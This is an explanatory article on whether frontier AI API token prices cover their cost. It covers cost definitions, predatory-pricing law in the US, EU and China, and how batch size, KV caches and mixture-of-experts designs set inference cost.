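# Whether frontier AI API prices are below cost, and how batching and hardware utilisation set the cost of inference

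## What it means to sell a token below cost

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build large language models, programs that read and write text, and sell access to them in two main ways. Ordinary users pay a monthly subscription for a chat or coding product, or use a free version. Software developers connect their own programs to a model through an API (application programming interface) and pay for the amount of text sent and received. That text is measured in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. The most capable models on sale at any time are called frontier models.

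People have long disputed whether API prices for frontier AI models cover what the tokens cost to produce. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) summarises the position of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who maintain that each model earns back what it cost and that a company loses money only because it is already paying for the next, larger one. Critics maintain that the companies sell tokens for less than they cost to produce, that investors pay the difference, and that prices will have to rise once investors stop. Much of the dispute is about the meaning of "cost", which can refer to at least four different sums of money.

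### What an API customer buys

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model in late 2026, is one example of how tokens are priced. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens of input, the text the customer sends, and $40 per million tokens of output, the text the model writes back. Cached input has a third price, $0.20 per million tokens. A model keeps no memory between requests, so a program that holds a long conversation with it resends the whole conversation at every turn. If the provider has kept its processed version of the earlier text, it can skip most of the work the second time, and it charges a fraction of the input price.

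OpenAI and Anthropic both calculate a bill by multiplying the tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding the results. For example, a coding agent is a program that lets a model work through a software task over many turns. In one turn it might send 100,000 tokens of earlier conversation, which the provider has cached, and 2,000 tokens of new material, and receive 1,000 tokens in reply. At Fable 5.2's prices, the cached input costs 2 cents, the new input 1.6 cents and the output 4 cents, for a total of 7.6 cents before a surcharge for storing the new text. Without the cache, the same turn would cost about 86 cents.

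The mixture of tokens therefore matters as much as the headline prices. The turn above costs 74 cents per million tokens overall, less than a fiftieth of the output price. Woolf's blog post *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) puts cached input at 96 to 99 percent of "token expenditure" in agentic coding. It concludes that Anthropic's 75 percent cut in the cached input price in September 2026 lowered the cost of using the model by 70 to 75 percent. That conclusion follows if the 96 to 99 percent is a share of spending. In the turn above, cached input is 97 percent of the tokens but only 26 percent of the bill after the cut. The cut would have lowered the price of that turn by 44 percent, from 17 cents to 9.5.

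Few large customers pay exactly the list price. Anthropic halves it for requests that don't need an immediate response, negotiates volume discounts case by case, and adds 10% for customers who need the computing to stay in the United States. It also sells a fast mode of Fable 5.2, up to 2.5 times as fast, for double the price. Anyone who compares price with cost first has to decide which of these prices to use.

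### How a model answers a request

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers its developer sets during training. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. To answer a request, a computer turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the parameters, layer after layer. The work runs on accelerators, chips that do this kind of multiplication very fast. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known.

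An accelerator supplies arithmetic capacity, memory and memory bandwidth, and an operator can run short of any one of these while having plenty of the others. Arithmetic capacity is the number of multiplications and additions the chip can do each second. Memory holds the model's parameters and the record of each conversation in progress. A frontier model needs more memory than one chip has, so operators spread the model over many linked chips. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which numbers travel from memory to the units that do the arithmetic.

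The model first reads the input, a stage called prefill. Because the whole input is available at the start, the chips can process thousands of tokens in parallel and use each parameter loaded from memory for all of them. This keeps the arithmetic units busy, so their speed limits how fast prefill runs. For each token, every layer also produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The model stores these in the KV cache and uses them to take earlier text into account when it processes later tokens.

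Decode comes next and is much slower. The model generates one token, adds it to the text, and runs again to generate the next. The KV cache saves it from reprocessing the earlier text, but each step still requires moving every active parameter and the KV cache from memory to the arithmetic units to produce a single token. If the active parameters fill 200 gigabytes and the chips holding them can together move 10,000 gigabytes a second, each step takes at least a fiftieth of a second, so one request can receive no more than 50 tokens a second however fast the arithmetic is. The arithmetic units are idle for most of that time, so operators process many requests in the same step, using one read of the parameters for all of them.

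The price list roughly follows these costs. Output takes more chip time per token than input does, and cached input skips prefill, so the provider only has to store the KV cache and load it back. But the ratio of output price to input price varies between models. It is five on Fable 5.2 and on OpenAI's rival model of September 2026, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists at $10 for input and $50 for output. On the older GPT-5.3, by OpenAI's rates, it is eight. According to Woolf, it was two on V4 Flash, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. Differences in design and commercial choices may each explain part of that spread. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut the cached price from a tenth of the input price to a fortieth without changing the input or output price.

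### Four costs for one price

A token's price alone is weak evidence of its cost. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model it had announced five weeks earlier, by 80 percent, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. Woolf places this in a series of cuts in which OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to respond to each other. The old price may have included a very wide margin, the new price may be below cost, or the model may have become much cheaper to serve. Telling which of these happened requires an estimate of the cost and a definition of which costs to count.

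The lowest measure of cost is marginal cost, the extra cost of answering one more request. If the chips are running and have room, it is little more than the cost of the additional electricity, because the company pays for the chips either way. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic usually contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and compares it to an airline that pays for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. Once the chips are full, the marginal cost jumps, because one more request either pushes out another or requires more chips. An unnamed industry insider told the Chinese newspaper Global Times (*Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves*, 2026) that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity, but gave no figures. If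 that were true, DeepSeek's prices would cover the marginal cost of a token and contribute almost nothing towards the chips.

Serving cost is the cost of all the computing a company uses to answer its customers. It includes the chips and the spare capacity the company keeps for busy hours. The inference margin is revenue minus serving cost, as a share of revenue.

To calculate gross margin, accountants subtract the whole direct cost of delivering the product, including costs such as customer support. Sevilla and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI note that accounting rules would also count the share of revenue that OpenAI passes to Microsoft by contract. They leave it out because they see it as a division of profits between two companies rather than a cost of running models. Other analysts could reasonably include it, and would get a lower margin from the same facts.

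Full cost adds everything else, including training, research, sales and the remaining staff. People dispute whether training a model belongs in the cost of its tokens, because the company spends that money before it sells the first token.

An invented example shows how much these sums can differ. A company charges a single price of $5 per million tokens. Each month, however many tokens it sells, it pays $23 million to rent chips, $5 million for customer support, and $40 million for training, research, other staff and sales. Electricity adds 20 cents per million tokens. The table gives the company's costs per million tokens at three levels of monthly sales, all of which the rented chips can handle.

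| Cost per million tokens | 5 trillion tokens sold | 10 trillion | 20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost, chips partly idle | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Serving cost | $4.80 | $2.50 | $1.35 |
| Direct cost, as in gross margin | $5.80 | $3.00 | $1.60 |
| Full cost | $13.80 | $7.00 | $3.60 |

At 10 trillion tokens a month, the company takes in $50 million. Its price is above the marginal, serving and direct costs, which gives it an inference margin of 50 percent and a gross margin of 40 percent. But the company loses $20 million a month because the full cost is $7 per million tokens. An executive who says that the company makes money on every token and a critic who says that it sells below cost would both be right. In the other columns, the same price is below the direct cost at half the sales volume and above the full cost at twice the volume on the same chips.

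Sevilla and colleagues found much the same pattern when they estimated OpenAI's finances for August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. Revenue of about $6 billion exceeded the $4 billion cost of computing for users, roughly matched the total once they added salaries, marketing and administration, and fell well short once they added research and development. These estimates come from press reports and cover every product OpenAI sold. Nobody outside the companies can fill in the table for a single API model. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that even Anthropic's filing omits the number of tokens processed for customers and the cost per token.

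### Subscriptions and free use

The dispute often conflates API sales with other kinds of use, such as subscriptions, for which "price per token" means something different or nothing at all. Anthropic sold Claude Opus 5, its July 2026 model, through its API at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports that the model was also included in subscriptions at $20 a month and at $100 to $200 a month. Subscribers pay a fixed amount while their use varies. At the API price, $20 buys 800,000 output tokens, so a subscriber on the $20 plan who uses more than that in a month pays less than an API customer would.

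A company can sell a subscriber tokens below its API price and still cover the cost of serving them. Suppose the invented company sells a $20 subscription, and a subscriber uses 6 million tokens in a month. Those tokens would cost $30 at the API price. If the company's total sales are 10 trillion tokens, serving this subscriber's tokens costs it $15. The subscriber gets a one-third discount, and the company still covers its serving cost. The gap between the subscription price and the API price for the same use shows only the size of the discount, so finding out whether the company loses money requires a separate estimate of cost.

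Free users pay nothing, but their requests occupy the same chips, so a company's margin depends on how it accounts for them. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on computing for all users in 2025, of which about $4.5 billion was for paying users. They put the total at $8.8 billion, which leaves a margin of 33 percent on revenue of about $13.1 billion. If OpenAI treats free use as advertising and counts only the cost of serving paying users, the margin is about 66 percent. Neither figure isolates the API, whose customers pay for what they use.

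### The cost that competition law uses

Courts have had to choose between these costs because many countries ban predatory pricing, which is selling below cost to drive out rivals. A judge can't apply such a ban without deciding which cost to use.

The leading American case on below-cost pricing, *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993), concerned a price war in cheap cigarettes. The U.S. Supreme Court required a plaintiff to prove that the rival's prices were below an appropriate measure of the rival's own costs, and that the rival had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses through higher prices later. Because the parties had agreed to use average variable cost (the costs that vary with output, divided by output), the Court declined to decide which measure is right in general, and lower courts have disagreed about it. Hemphill and Weiser argue in *Beyond Brooke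 Group* that plaintiffs have some freedom to choose the measure, including incremental cost, which is the cost that the extra output adds.

The Court accepted that a reasonable jury could have found 18 months of sales below cost, but the plaintiff still lost because nothing suggested that the defendant would later gain the power to raise prices enough to recoup its losses. The Court added that a claim may fail at an early stage where new firms can enter easily, or where the defendant lacks the capacity to take over its rivals' customers. Both points bear on AI. According to Woolf, developers can switch to another company's model by changing a line of text in their software. A company short of chips could not serve its rivals' customers even if it won them.

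In the European Union the rule applies only to dominant companies, but it is stricter once it applies. The European Commission (2026), in the guidelines on abuse of dominance that it adopted on September 3, treats a price below average variable cost as predatory. A price above that level but below average total cost, which includes fixed costs, is predatory if it is part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition. A price above average total cost is never predatory. The Commission need not show that the company could recoup its losses. The guidelines bind only the Commission, though national courts may draw on them, according to the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse*.

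The European Commission may use average avoidable cost in place of average variable cost. This covers what the company would have saved by not producing the output in question, including the cost of any capacity added to produce it. In place of average total cost, the Commission may use long-run average incremental cost, which covers all costs attributable to one product over its life, including money spent on it before sales began, but excludes costs the company would have borne without the product.

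China bans selling below cost to crowd out competitors, but the ban in the current Price Law covers only goods, according to experts quoted in China Daily's *Pricing law overhaul to ensure fair competition*. A draft revision would extend it to services, and so, presumably, to tokens. *市场监管总局：“十五五”时期加快修订价格法 严打恶意低价竞争* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that the revision was still pending on September 20, 2026, when the market regulator promised to speed it up and to help industry associations draw up standards for calculating costs. A notice on industrial products from the same month gives some idea of the standard the authorities prefer. *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (闫, 2026) explains that officials start from the company's own cost of making the specific product and, if they cannot calculate that, use the industry average less a certain margin.

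For an AI company, chip rent would be the hardest cost to classify. The European Commission treats more costs as variable the longer the period and the larger the change in output. Over a single month the invented company's rent is fixed, and at 10 trillion tokens its average variable cost is 20 cents per million. Over two years, long enough for its contracts to run out, the rent becomes variable and the figure rises to $2.50. A price of $1 would therefore pass the test over one month but fail it over two years. The actual price of $5 passes over both periods, but it is below the full cost of $7, so a dominant company that charged it would be at risk if there were evidence of a plan against its rivals. The long-run measure would include the cost of training that particular model, but not research that served all the company's models.

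## How batch size sets the cost of a token

The invented company's serving cost per token fell as it sold more tokens on the same rented chips. On real chips, the cost can fall much more steeply, because the chips read the model's parameters once per decode step for all the requests in that step. The serving cost of a token therefore depends heavily on the batch size, the number of requests a model instance processes together in one step.

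### Reading once, calculating many times

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts from the simplest case: one chip, short conversations and a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The calculation needs five quantities:

- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- p is the number of bytes each parameter takes up in memory.
- b is the batch size.
- B is the chip's memory bandwidth, in bytes per second.
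- C is the chip's arithmetic capacity, in operations per second, where an operation is one multiplication or one addition.

Reading the pN bytes of parameters takes pN/B seconds in each decode step, however many requests share the reading. The arithmetic grows with the batch. For every request the chip multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2N operations per request and takes 2Nb/C seconds for the whole batch. Because a chip can load the next parameters while it calculates with the previous ones, the step lasts as long as the slower of the two jobs:

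time per step = max( pN/B , 2Nb/C )

A step gives every request in the batch one new token. Dividing by b gives the chip time behind each token:

chip-seconds per token = max( pN/(bB) , 2N/C )

Multiplying this by the chip's rent per second turns it into money. The reading term, pN/(bB), shrinks as the batch grows, because more requests share one reading. The arithmetic term, 2N/C, doesn't depend on the batch, so it sets a floor. The two terms are equal when pN/B = 2Nb/C. N cancels, and the batch size at that point is

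b* = pC/(2B)

Until the batch reaches b* requests, adding another doesn't lengthen the step, so the extra request is free and every token gets cheaper. Beyond b*, each extra request lengthens the step for everyone without lowering the cost per token. Erdil concludes that an operator with more than b* requests should start a second copy of the model instead of enlarging the batch.

### A model with 70 billion parameters

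Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, is still a common yardstick. Singh's *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives its rated speeds as 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory. Erdil assumes it rents for $2 an hour. A dense model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, fills 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. If communication between the chips takes no time, spreading the model over several chips shortens the step and raises the rent by the same factor, so the cost per token and b* stay the same.

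Reading the model's 140 gigabytes of weights takes 41.8 milliseconds of chip time, which costs about $0.000023. If the chips serve one request at a time, each token costs that much to read for, or $23 per million tokens. If 32 requests share the reading, the cost falls to $0.73 per million. The arithmetic for one token is 140 billion operations, which take 0.14 milliseconds and cost $0.08 per million tokens. Reading and arithmetic take equal time at a batch size of 2 × 989.5 trillion / (2 × 3.35 trillion), or about 295 requests.

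| Batch size | Ideal cost per million output tokens | Share of arithmetic capacity in use | Speed per user on two chips, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $23.22 | 0.3% | 48 |
| 8 | $2.90 | 3% | 48 |
| 32 | $0.73 | 11% | 48 |
| 128 | $0.18 | 43% | 48 |
| 295 | $0.08 | 100% | 48 |
| 590 | $0.08 | 100% | 24 |

Serving one user costs 295 times as much per token as serving 295 users with the same model on the same chips. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip startup MatX, draws the same curve in an April 2026 lecture (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Reiner Pope*) and says unbatched requests can cost a thousand times as much as batched ones. His figure is higher partly because his main example is a mixture-of-experts model, whose best batch size is several times larger.

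The best batch size depends on the chip and the number format, but not on the size of the model. Storing the parameters at 8 bits halves the reading, and the H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so the cost halves and b* stays at 295. According to Pope, the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth that determines b* has stayed fairly stable over several generations of Nvidia chips. The H20, a version that Nvidia made for export, is an exception. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) lists it with more bandwidth than the H100, at 4 trillion bytes a second, but less than a sixth of the arithmetic speed. Its b* for a dense model at 8 bits is only 37. By the formula, the H20 needs about 16 percent less chip time per token than the H100 at a batch of 32, but nearly seven times as much at 295. Which chip is cheaper to use can therefore depend on how many requests the operator has.

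*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, which Pope co-wrote, derives a b* of 240 for Google's TPU v5e accelerator. It also checks the shape of the curve by timing a small model on real hardware at increasing batch sizes. The time per step rose very slowly up to a batch of about 240, and in proportion to the batch after that.

### Why real systems cost more

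No operator reaches the $0.08, partly because chips don't sustain their rated speeds. Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains 70 percent of its rated arithmetic and 75 percent of its rated bandwidth, which raises the floor to $0.11. Liu measured somewhat higher rates on a cluster of H20s, at 89 percent of peak arithmetic and 81 percent of peak bandwidth.

The formula also assumes that reading and arithmetic overlap perfectly. If they never overlapped, each step would take the sum of their times, and the cost at a batch of 295 would double to $0.16. Liu recommends calculating the cost both ways and seeing where a real system falls between them. When overlap is imperfect, reading still adds time to every step, so it is worthwhile to go beyond b*. With no overlap at all, a batch of 590 would lower the cost to $0.12. Pope advises doubling or tripling the theoretical batch in practice.

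Chips that share a model also have to exchange partial results several times in every layer, and each exchange has a start-up delay however little data it carries. If the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, as Meta's Llama 3 70B does, and runs on eight H100s, Erdil's figures imply that these delays add about 4 milliseconds to a step that would ideally take 5. Sending the data takes additional time. On Liu's cluster, the network moved data at 43 gigabytes a second during these exchanges, although it was rated for 100.

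The formula also leaves out the rereading of the KV cache. Finn's *How fast can an LLM go?* considers a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, serving 64 users whose conversations average about 1,500 tokens. The KV caches add 16 gigabytes of reading to the 69 gigabytes for the parameters. With 295 users at the same conversation length, the caches would require more reading than the parameters. The $0.08 figure therefore applies only to very short conversations.

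Erdil's fuller model includes these effects and sets the batch size and number of chips using a guess at how much customers will pay for speed. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, it gives eight chips, a batch of 127 and a cost of $0.52 per million tokens. The simple formula gives $0.18 for that batch, about a third as much. Finn found a similar gap between published benchmark results and ideal figures, with most systems reaching between 20 and 50 percent of the ideal.

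### Why output costs more than input

In prefill, the tokens of a prompt share one reading of the parameters, as separate requests do in decode, so the number of input tokens replaces b in the formula. A prompt of 295 tokens keeps an H100's arithmetic units fully busy, so input at that length or longer costs the ideal $0.08 per million tokens even with no other customer on the machine. Output tokens reach that cost only when the GPU is generating 295 responses at once. How To Scale Your Model notes that prompts routinely exceed the equivalent threshold of 240 tokens on a TPU, but that 240 simultaneous responses are hard to achieve outside bulk work.

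Under the formula, an output token costs b*/b times as much as an input token when the batch size b is smaller than b*. The ratio is about nine at a batch size of 32 and five at a batch size of 59. Output tokens are also five times the price of input tokens in Claude Fable 5.2's price list.

*SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested how far prefill and decode depend on different parts of the chip by simulating an H100 running BLOOM, a dense open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, and weakening one part at a time. Cutting memory bandwidth by 40 percent slowed prefill by only 17 percent. Halving arithmetic capacity slowed decode, at a batch size of 64, by only 22 percent. The simple formula predicts no slowdown in either case, because both workloads are far enough from the balance point. The small slowdowns in the simulation show that the division between the memory and arithmetic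 limits is less sharp when the chip is modelled in more detail.

Short prompts can be exceptions to the rule. A prompt of 100 tokens processed alone would cost about three times as much per token as one of 1,000, because loading the parameters from memory would take longer than the computation. *LAPS* (2026), a paper on a serving system of the same name, calculates that short additions to a long conversation are also limited by memory bandwidth, because the model has to read the stored history as well. Chat messages and the small steps of a coding agent often take this form.

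Prices only loosely follow the difference in cost between input and output tokens. Erdil estimates that decode uses about 17 percent of an H100's arithmetic capacity in one typical set-up and that prefill would use 50 percent or more, so input should cost about a third as much as output. That matched the ratio OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in 2024. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4o's prices in January 2025 as $2.50 for input and $10 for output, a ratio of four. In the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, Pope and his host take a fivefold price gap as a sign that the companies charging it are very short of memory bandwidth during decode. That follows only if a company sets both prices at the same multiple of cost, which it does not have to do.

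### Fixed and continuous batches

An operator benefits from being able to process 295 requests together only if it can keep all 295 places filled. In the simplest arrangement, a server collects a group of requests, runs prefill for all of them, and then decodes until the last response is complete. How To Scale Your Model describes three kinds of waste in this arrangement: every user waits for the whole group's prefill before seeing any output, the server pads short prompts to the length of the longest, and a request that finishes early leaves its place empty until the others are done.

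Batch slots left empty when short responses finish raise the cost per token. Suppose a server runs fixed batches of 32, in which eight responses are 100 tokens long, eight are 200, eight are 300 and eight are 1,000. The batch runs for 1,000 steps and could have produced 32,000 tokens, but it produces 12,800. On average, about 13 requests are active, and the ideal cost rises from $0.73 to $1.81 per million tokens.

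Continuous batching avoids this by choosing the members of the batch again at every step. Orca, a research system from 2022, introduced the method, and the open-source serving program vLLM helped to make it standard. Finn describes how vLLM's scheduler, the part of the program that decides what to run next, builds each step:

1. The scheduler starts with a budget, the largest number of tokens it will process in one step.
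2. Responses already in progress come first, and each uses one token of the budget.
3. The scheduler fills the rest of the budget with input tokens from new requests. If a prompt is too long to fit, it processes the prompt in chunks over several steps.
4. When a response finishes, its place becomes free, and a waiting request can take it in the next step.

In the example above, the eight shortest responses would leave the batch after 100 steps and new requests would take their places. With enough requests waiting, the batch size would stay at 32 and the cost at $0.73.

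A server that stops to process a whole prompt pauses everyone else's output. Splitting the prompt into small chunks avoids the pause and uses arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. With 64 responses in progress on an H100, each step has room for about 231 input tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit. In Finn's example of 64 users, each with a prompt and a response of 1,024 tokens, all the prefill fits into this spare capacity and in theory adds no time. In practice it adds some, because the chip rereads the early part of a long prompt's KV cache for each later chunk.

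When a server works this way, input and output tokens are joint products. One step processes both, so any division of its cost between them is an accounting choice. An operator can instead run prefill and decode on separate chips, as Zhang and colleagues report DeepSeek does. The operator can then measure the two costs separately, but must send every KV cache across a network.

### Hobbyists and large providers

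Two H100s rented at $2 an hour each cost $96 a day, however many tokens they generate. With 295 requests always in progress, they would ideally generate about 14,000 tokens a second, or 1.2 billion a day, at $0.08 per million. One person using the same model without a break would get 4.1 million tokens a day at $23 per million. If that person needed only 200,000 tokens a day and still rented the chips around the clock, the cost would be $480 per million.

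*When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, by the American insurer GEICO, treats the cost of a token as dependent on traffic as well as on the model and the chip. It uses Little's law from queueing theory, by which the average number of requests in progress equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one takes. In its ideal example, a 500-token response takes a little over 10 seconds, so keeping 295 requests in progress requires about 28 new ones every second, day and night. Few people or firms that host a model for themselves have that much traffic.

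Large providers have far more traffic than they need to fill a batch. Pope estimates that a batch of about 2,000 requests is enough for a large mixture-of-experts model and would produce about 128,000 tokens a second. As he recalls from Google's announcements, that is roughly a thousandth of the traffic of its Gemini models. Pope says a batch leaves every 20 milliseconds whether or not it is full, so a request that just misses one waits no longer than that for the next.

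Goedecke argues in *Why DeepSeek is cheap at scale but expensive to run locally* that a single user would get poor value from DeepSeek's V3 model even with all the necessary hardware, because the hardware would spend its time waiting for parameters. People sometimes rent chips, run an open-weight model, find that each token costs many times the API price, and conclude that the API must be losing money. That doesn't follow unless their batches were about as large as the provider's. In 2024 the hosting company Fireworks sold Llama 3 70B at 90 cents per million tokens, while a single user would have paid $23 in chip rent for the same number. Erdil estimated that Fireworks's price was higher than its own chip rental cost, but less than double it.

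A smaller competitor hosting that model at the same price of 90 cents per million tokens would lose money with an average batch of eight, because each million tokens would cost it $2.90 even on ideal hardware. A host with an average batch of 128 would still have a margin if its real costs were three times the ideal.

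## What limits the batch: long contexts, sparse models and speed

The ideal cost of $0.08 per million output tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model assumes very short conversations, but people paste long documents into their prompts and coding agents build up long histories. The KV caches of such requests fill the chips' memory and add to the data the chips must read in every decode step. Each cache belongs to one request, so a bigger batch doesn't spread the time spent reading it over more requests.

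### The KV cache at 8,000 tokens

Each layer's keys and values come in separate sets, one for each of its KV heads. Heads are the parts of a layer that look up earlier text in parallel. Erdil gives the size of the cache as a product:

cache per request = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 counts the key and the value. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and eight KV heads with 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number, so each token takes about 328 kilobytes. The same calculation gives 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, matching the figure in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (Mazurek and Schreiber, 2025). A context of 8,192 tokens takes up 2.68 gigabytes on the 70-billion-parameter model.

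Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. The parameters fill 140 of them, and the remaining 500 hold the caches of 186 requests. In the ideal case, a decode step for those requests works out as follows:

1. The chips read 140 gigabytes of parameters and 499 gigabytes of caches, 639 in all.
2. Together they read 26.8 trillion bytes a second, so the reading takes 23.9 milliseconds.
3. The arithmetic for 186 tokens, including the comparison of each new token with the earlier text, takes only 3.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are idle for most of the step.
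4. Eight chips rent for $16 an hour, so the step costs $0.000106. Divided among 186 tokens, that is $0.57 per million.

Reading the caches accounts for $0.45 of the $0.57, and no batch size can reduce it. More memory would let more requests share the parameters, but would save at most $0.12. Two H100s have so little memory that the parameters leave room for only seven such requests, and the ideal cost rises to $3.76.

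The effect grows with the length of the conversation. Erdil calculates it for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters and a cache of about 360 kilobytes per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens.

An output price below that figure doesn't show that the host loses money, because the customer also pays for the input. If a host charges 90 cents per million tokens for both input and output, and a customer sends 8,192 tokens and receives 500, the host takes in 0.78 cents, nearly all of it from input. Its ideal cost is about 0.06 cents for prefill and 0.03 cents for decode, so it would still have a margin if real costs were several times higher. Some providers have also charged higher rates for long contexts. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, Claude Opus 4.6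 cost $25 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $37.50 for longer ones.

### Smaller caches and cached input

Llama 3 70B already uses grouped-query attention to reduce its KV cache. Each group of eight attention heads shares one KV head, so the model's 64 attention heads need only eight. If every attention head had its own keys and values, a request with 8,192 tokens of context would need 21.5 gigabytes of cache, eight H100s would hold 23 requests, and the ideal cost would be $4.57 per million output tokens.

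DeepSeek went further in its V3 model with multi-head latent attention. For each token, every layer compresses the keys and values of all 128 heads into 512 numbers and stores 64 more that help to encode the token's position. Mazurek and Schreiber multiply these 576 numbers by 61 layers and two bytes to get 70 kilobytes per token, about a fifth of Llama 3 70B's figure. But the model does more arithmetic to read the cache, about four times as much by Erdil's estimate. At contexts as short as 10,000 tokens, arithmetic can become the limit again.

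Storing the cache at 8 bits per number instead of 16 halves its size, and using 4 bits halves it again. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes a model that uses a 4-bit cache, merges several tokens into one entry and lets layers share entries. Its main cache takes up 890 bytes per token, a 437th of what DeepSeek's first model needed, so 8,192 tokens fill about 7 megabytes. The model also keeps a separate cache of recent text, which stops growing after a fixed number of tokens. It uses a small index to score the stored entries, and each layer reads only the 512 most relevant. DeepSeek calculates that extending the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the arithmetic per output token by only a quarter.

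Long contexts are therefore expensive to serve on some models and cheap on others, so an outsider who doesn't know a closed model's cache design can misjudge its serving cost by a large factor. The $0.57 figure is a fair estimate of the ideal cost for Llama 3 70B, a 2024 design, but a poor guide to the cost of a frontier model of late 2026.

Cache size also affects the cost of cached input. Between messages, the operator can keep a request's cache in ordinary server memory or on disk. Reloading it avoids repeating the prefill, which for 8,192 tokens would keep the arithmetic units of eight H100s busy for about 145 milliseconds. Mazurek and Schreiber note that loading a long conversation from disk is often faster than recomputing it, and that disk copies can last for days. The cache for a 100,000-token conversation takes up 33 gigabytes with Llama 3 70B and about 89 megabytes with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash,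 so DeepSeek's is far cheaper to store and move.

A low price for cached input, such as the $0.50 per million tokens that Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists for Claude Opus 5, reflects only the saving in prefill. During generation, the model must read a reloaded cache at every step, just as it would a newly computed one, and the provider recovers that cost through the output price.

### Mixture-of-experts models

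A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its parameters into small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. In 58 of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, a routing step picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one more expert processes every token. Each token uses about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, so it needs about half as much arithmetic as a token in the 70-billion-parameter dense model, although DeepSeek-V3 is nearly ten times as large.

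The chips save on reading as well, but only while the batch is small, because different tokens need different experts. Mazurek and Schreiber, who work at the German company Aleph Alpha, treat each token's choice as a random draw. One token passes over a given expert with a probability of 31/32, and b tokens all pass over it with a probability of (31/32)^b. The number of experts that a layer is expected to use for a batch of b is

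256 × (1 − (31/32)^b)

The table applies this to H100s at $2 an hour, with 8-bit parameters. It counts only the reading of parameters, not caches, network traffic or duplicate copies.

| Batch size | Experts in use per layer, of 256 | Gigabytes read per request | Reading cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 37 | $6.14 |
| 8 | 57 | 20 | $3.39 |
| 32 | 163 | 14 | $2.25 |
| 128 | 252 | 5.2 | $0.85 |
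| 512 | 256 | 1.3 | $0.22 |

Increasing the batch from one request to 32 cuts a dense model's reading cost by a factor of 32, but DeepSeek-V3's by a factor of less than three. Above 128 requests, the chips read nearly all of DeepSeek-V3 at every step, so its reading cost falls in proportion to the batch size, as a dense model's does. Reading and arithmetic take equal time at about 5,400 requests, which is 295 times the ratio of total to active parameters. The ideal cost at that batch size is about $0.02 per million tokens, a quarter of the floor for the 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

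Few operators could run such a batch. The parameters alone fill 671 gigabytes, more than one server with eight H100s can hold, and 5,400 requests with 8,192 tokens of context would need another 3.1 terabytes for their caches. Mazurek and Schreiber estimate that a cluster of 32 H100s has about 20 gigabytes per chip left for caches, so the 3.1 terabytes would take more than 150 chips. With contexts of 32,768 tokens, the 32-chip cluster can hold at most 279 requests. When they tested such a cluster on competition mathematics problems, it ran short of cache memory above 1,024 requests and began to drop conversations from memory.

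To avoid storing many copies of the experts, operators give each chip a share of them, which is called expert parallelism. At every layer, the chips send each token's intermediate result to the chips that hold its experts, which send back their outputs. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) warns that these two exchanges can dominate the running time as clusters grow.

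DeepSeek-V3 generates 11.8 megabytes of traffic between chips per output token, according to Mazurek and Schreiber's formula. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes a second to chips in the same server but only 50 to chips in another. If the chips did nothing else while sending data, the traffic would add about $0.13 per million tokens over the slow links and $0.015 over the fast ones, whatever the batch size. DeepSeek reduces this idle time by splitting the batch in two, so that the chips process one half while the other half's data travels. Mazurek and Schreiber say that this can nearly halve the running time in some cases.

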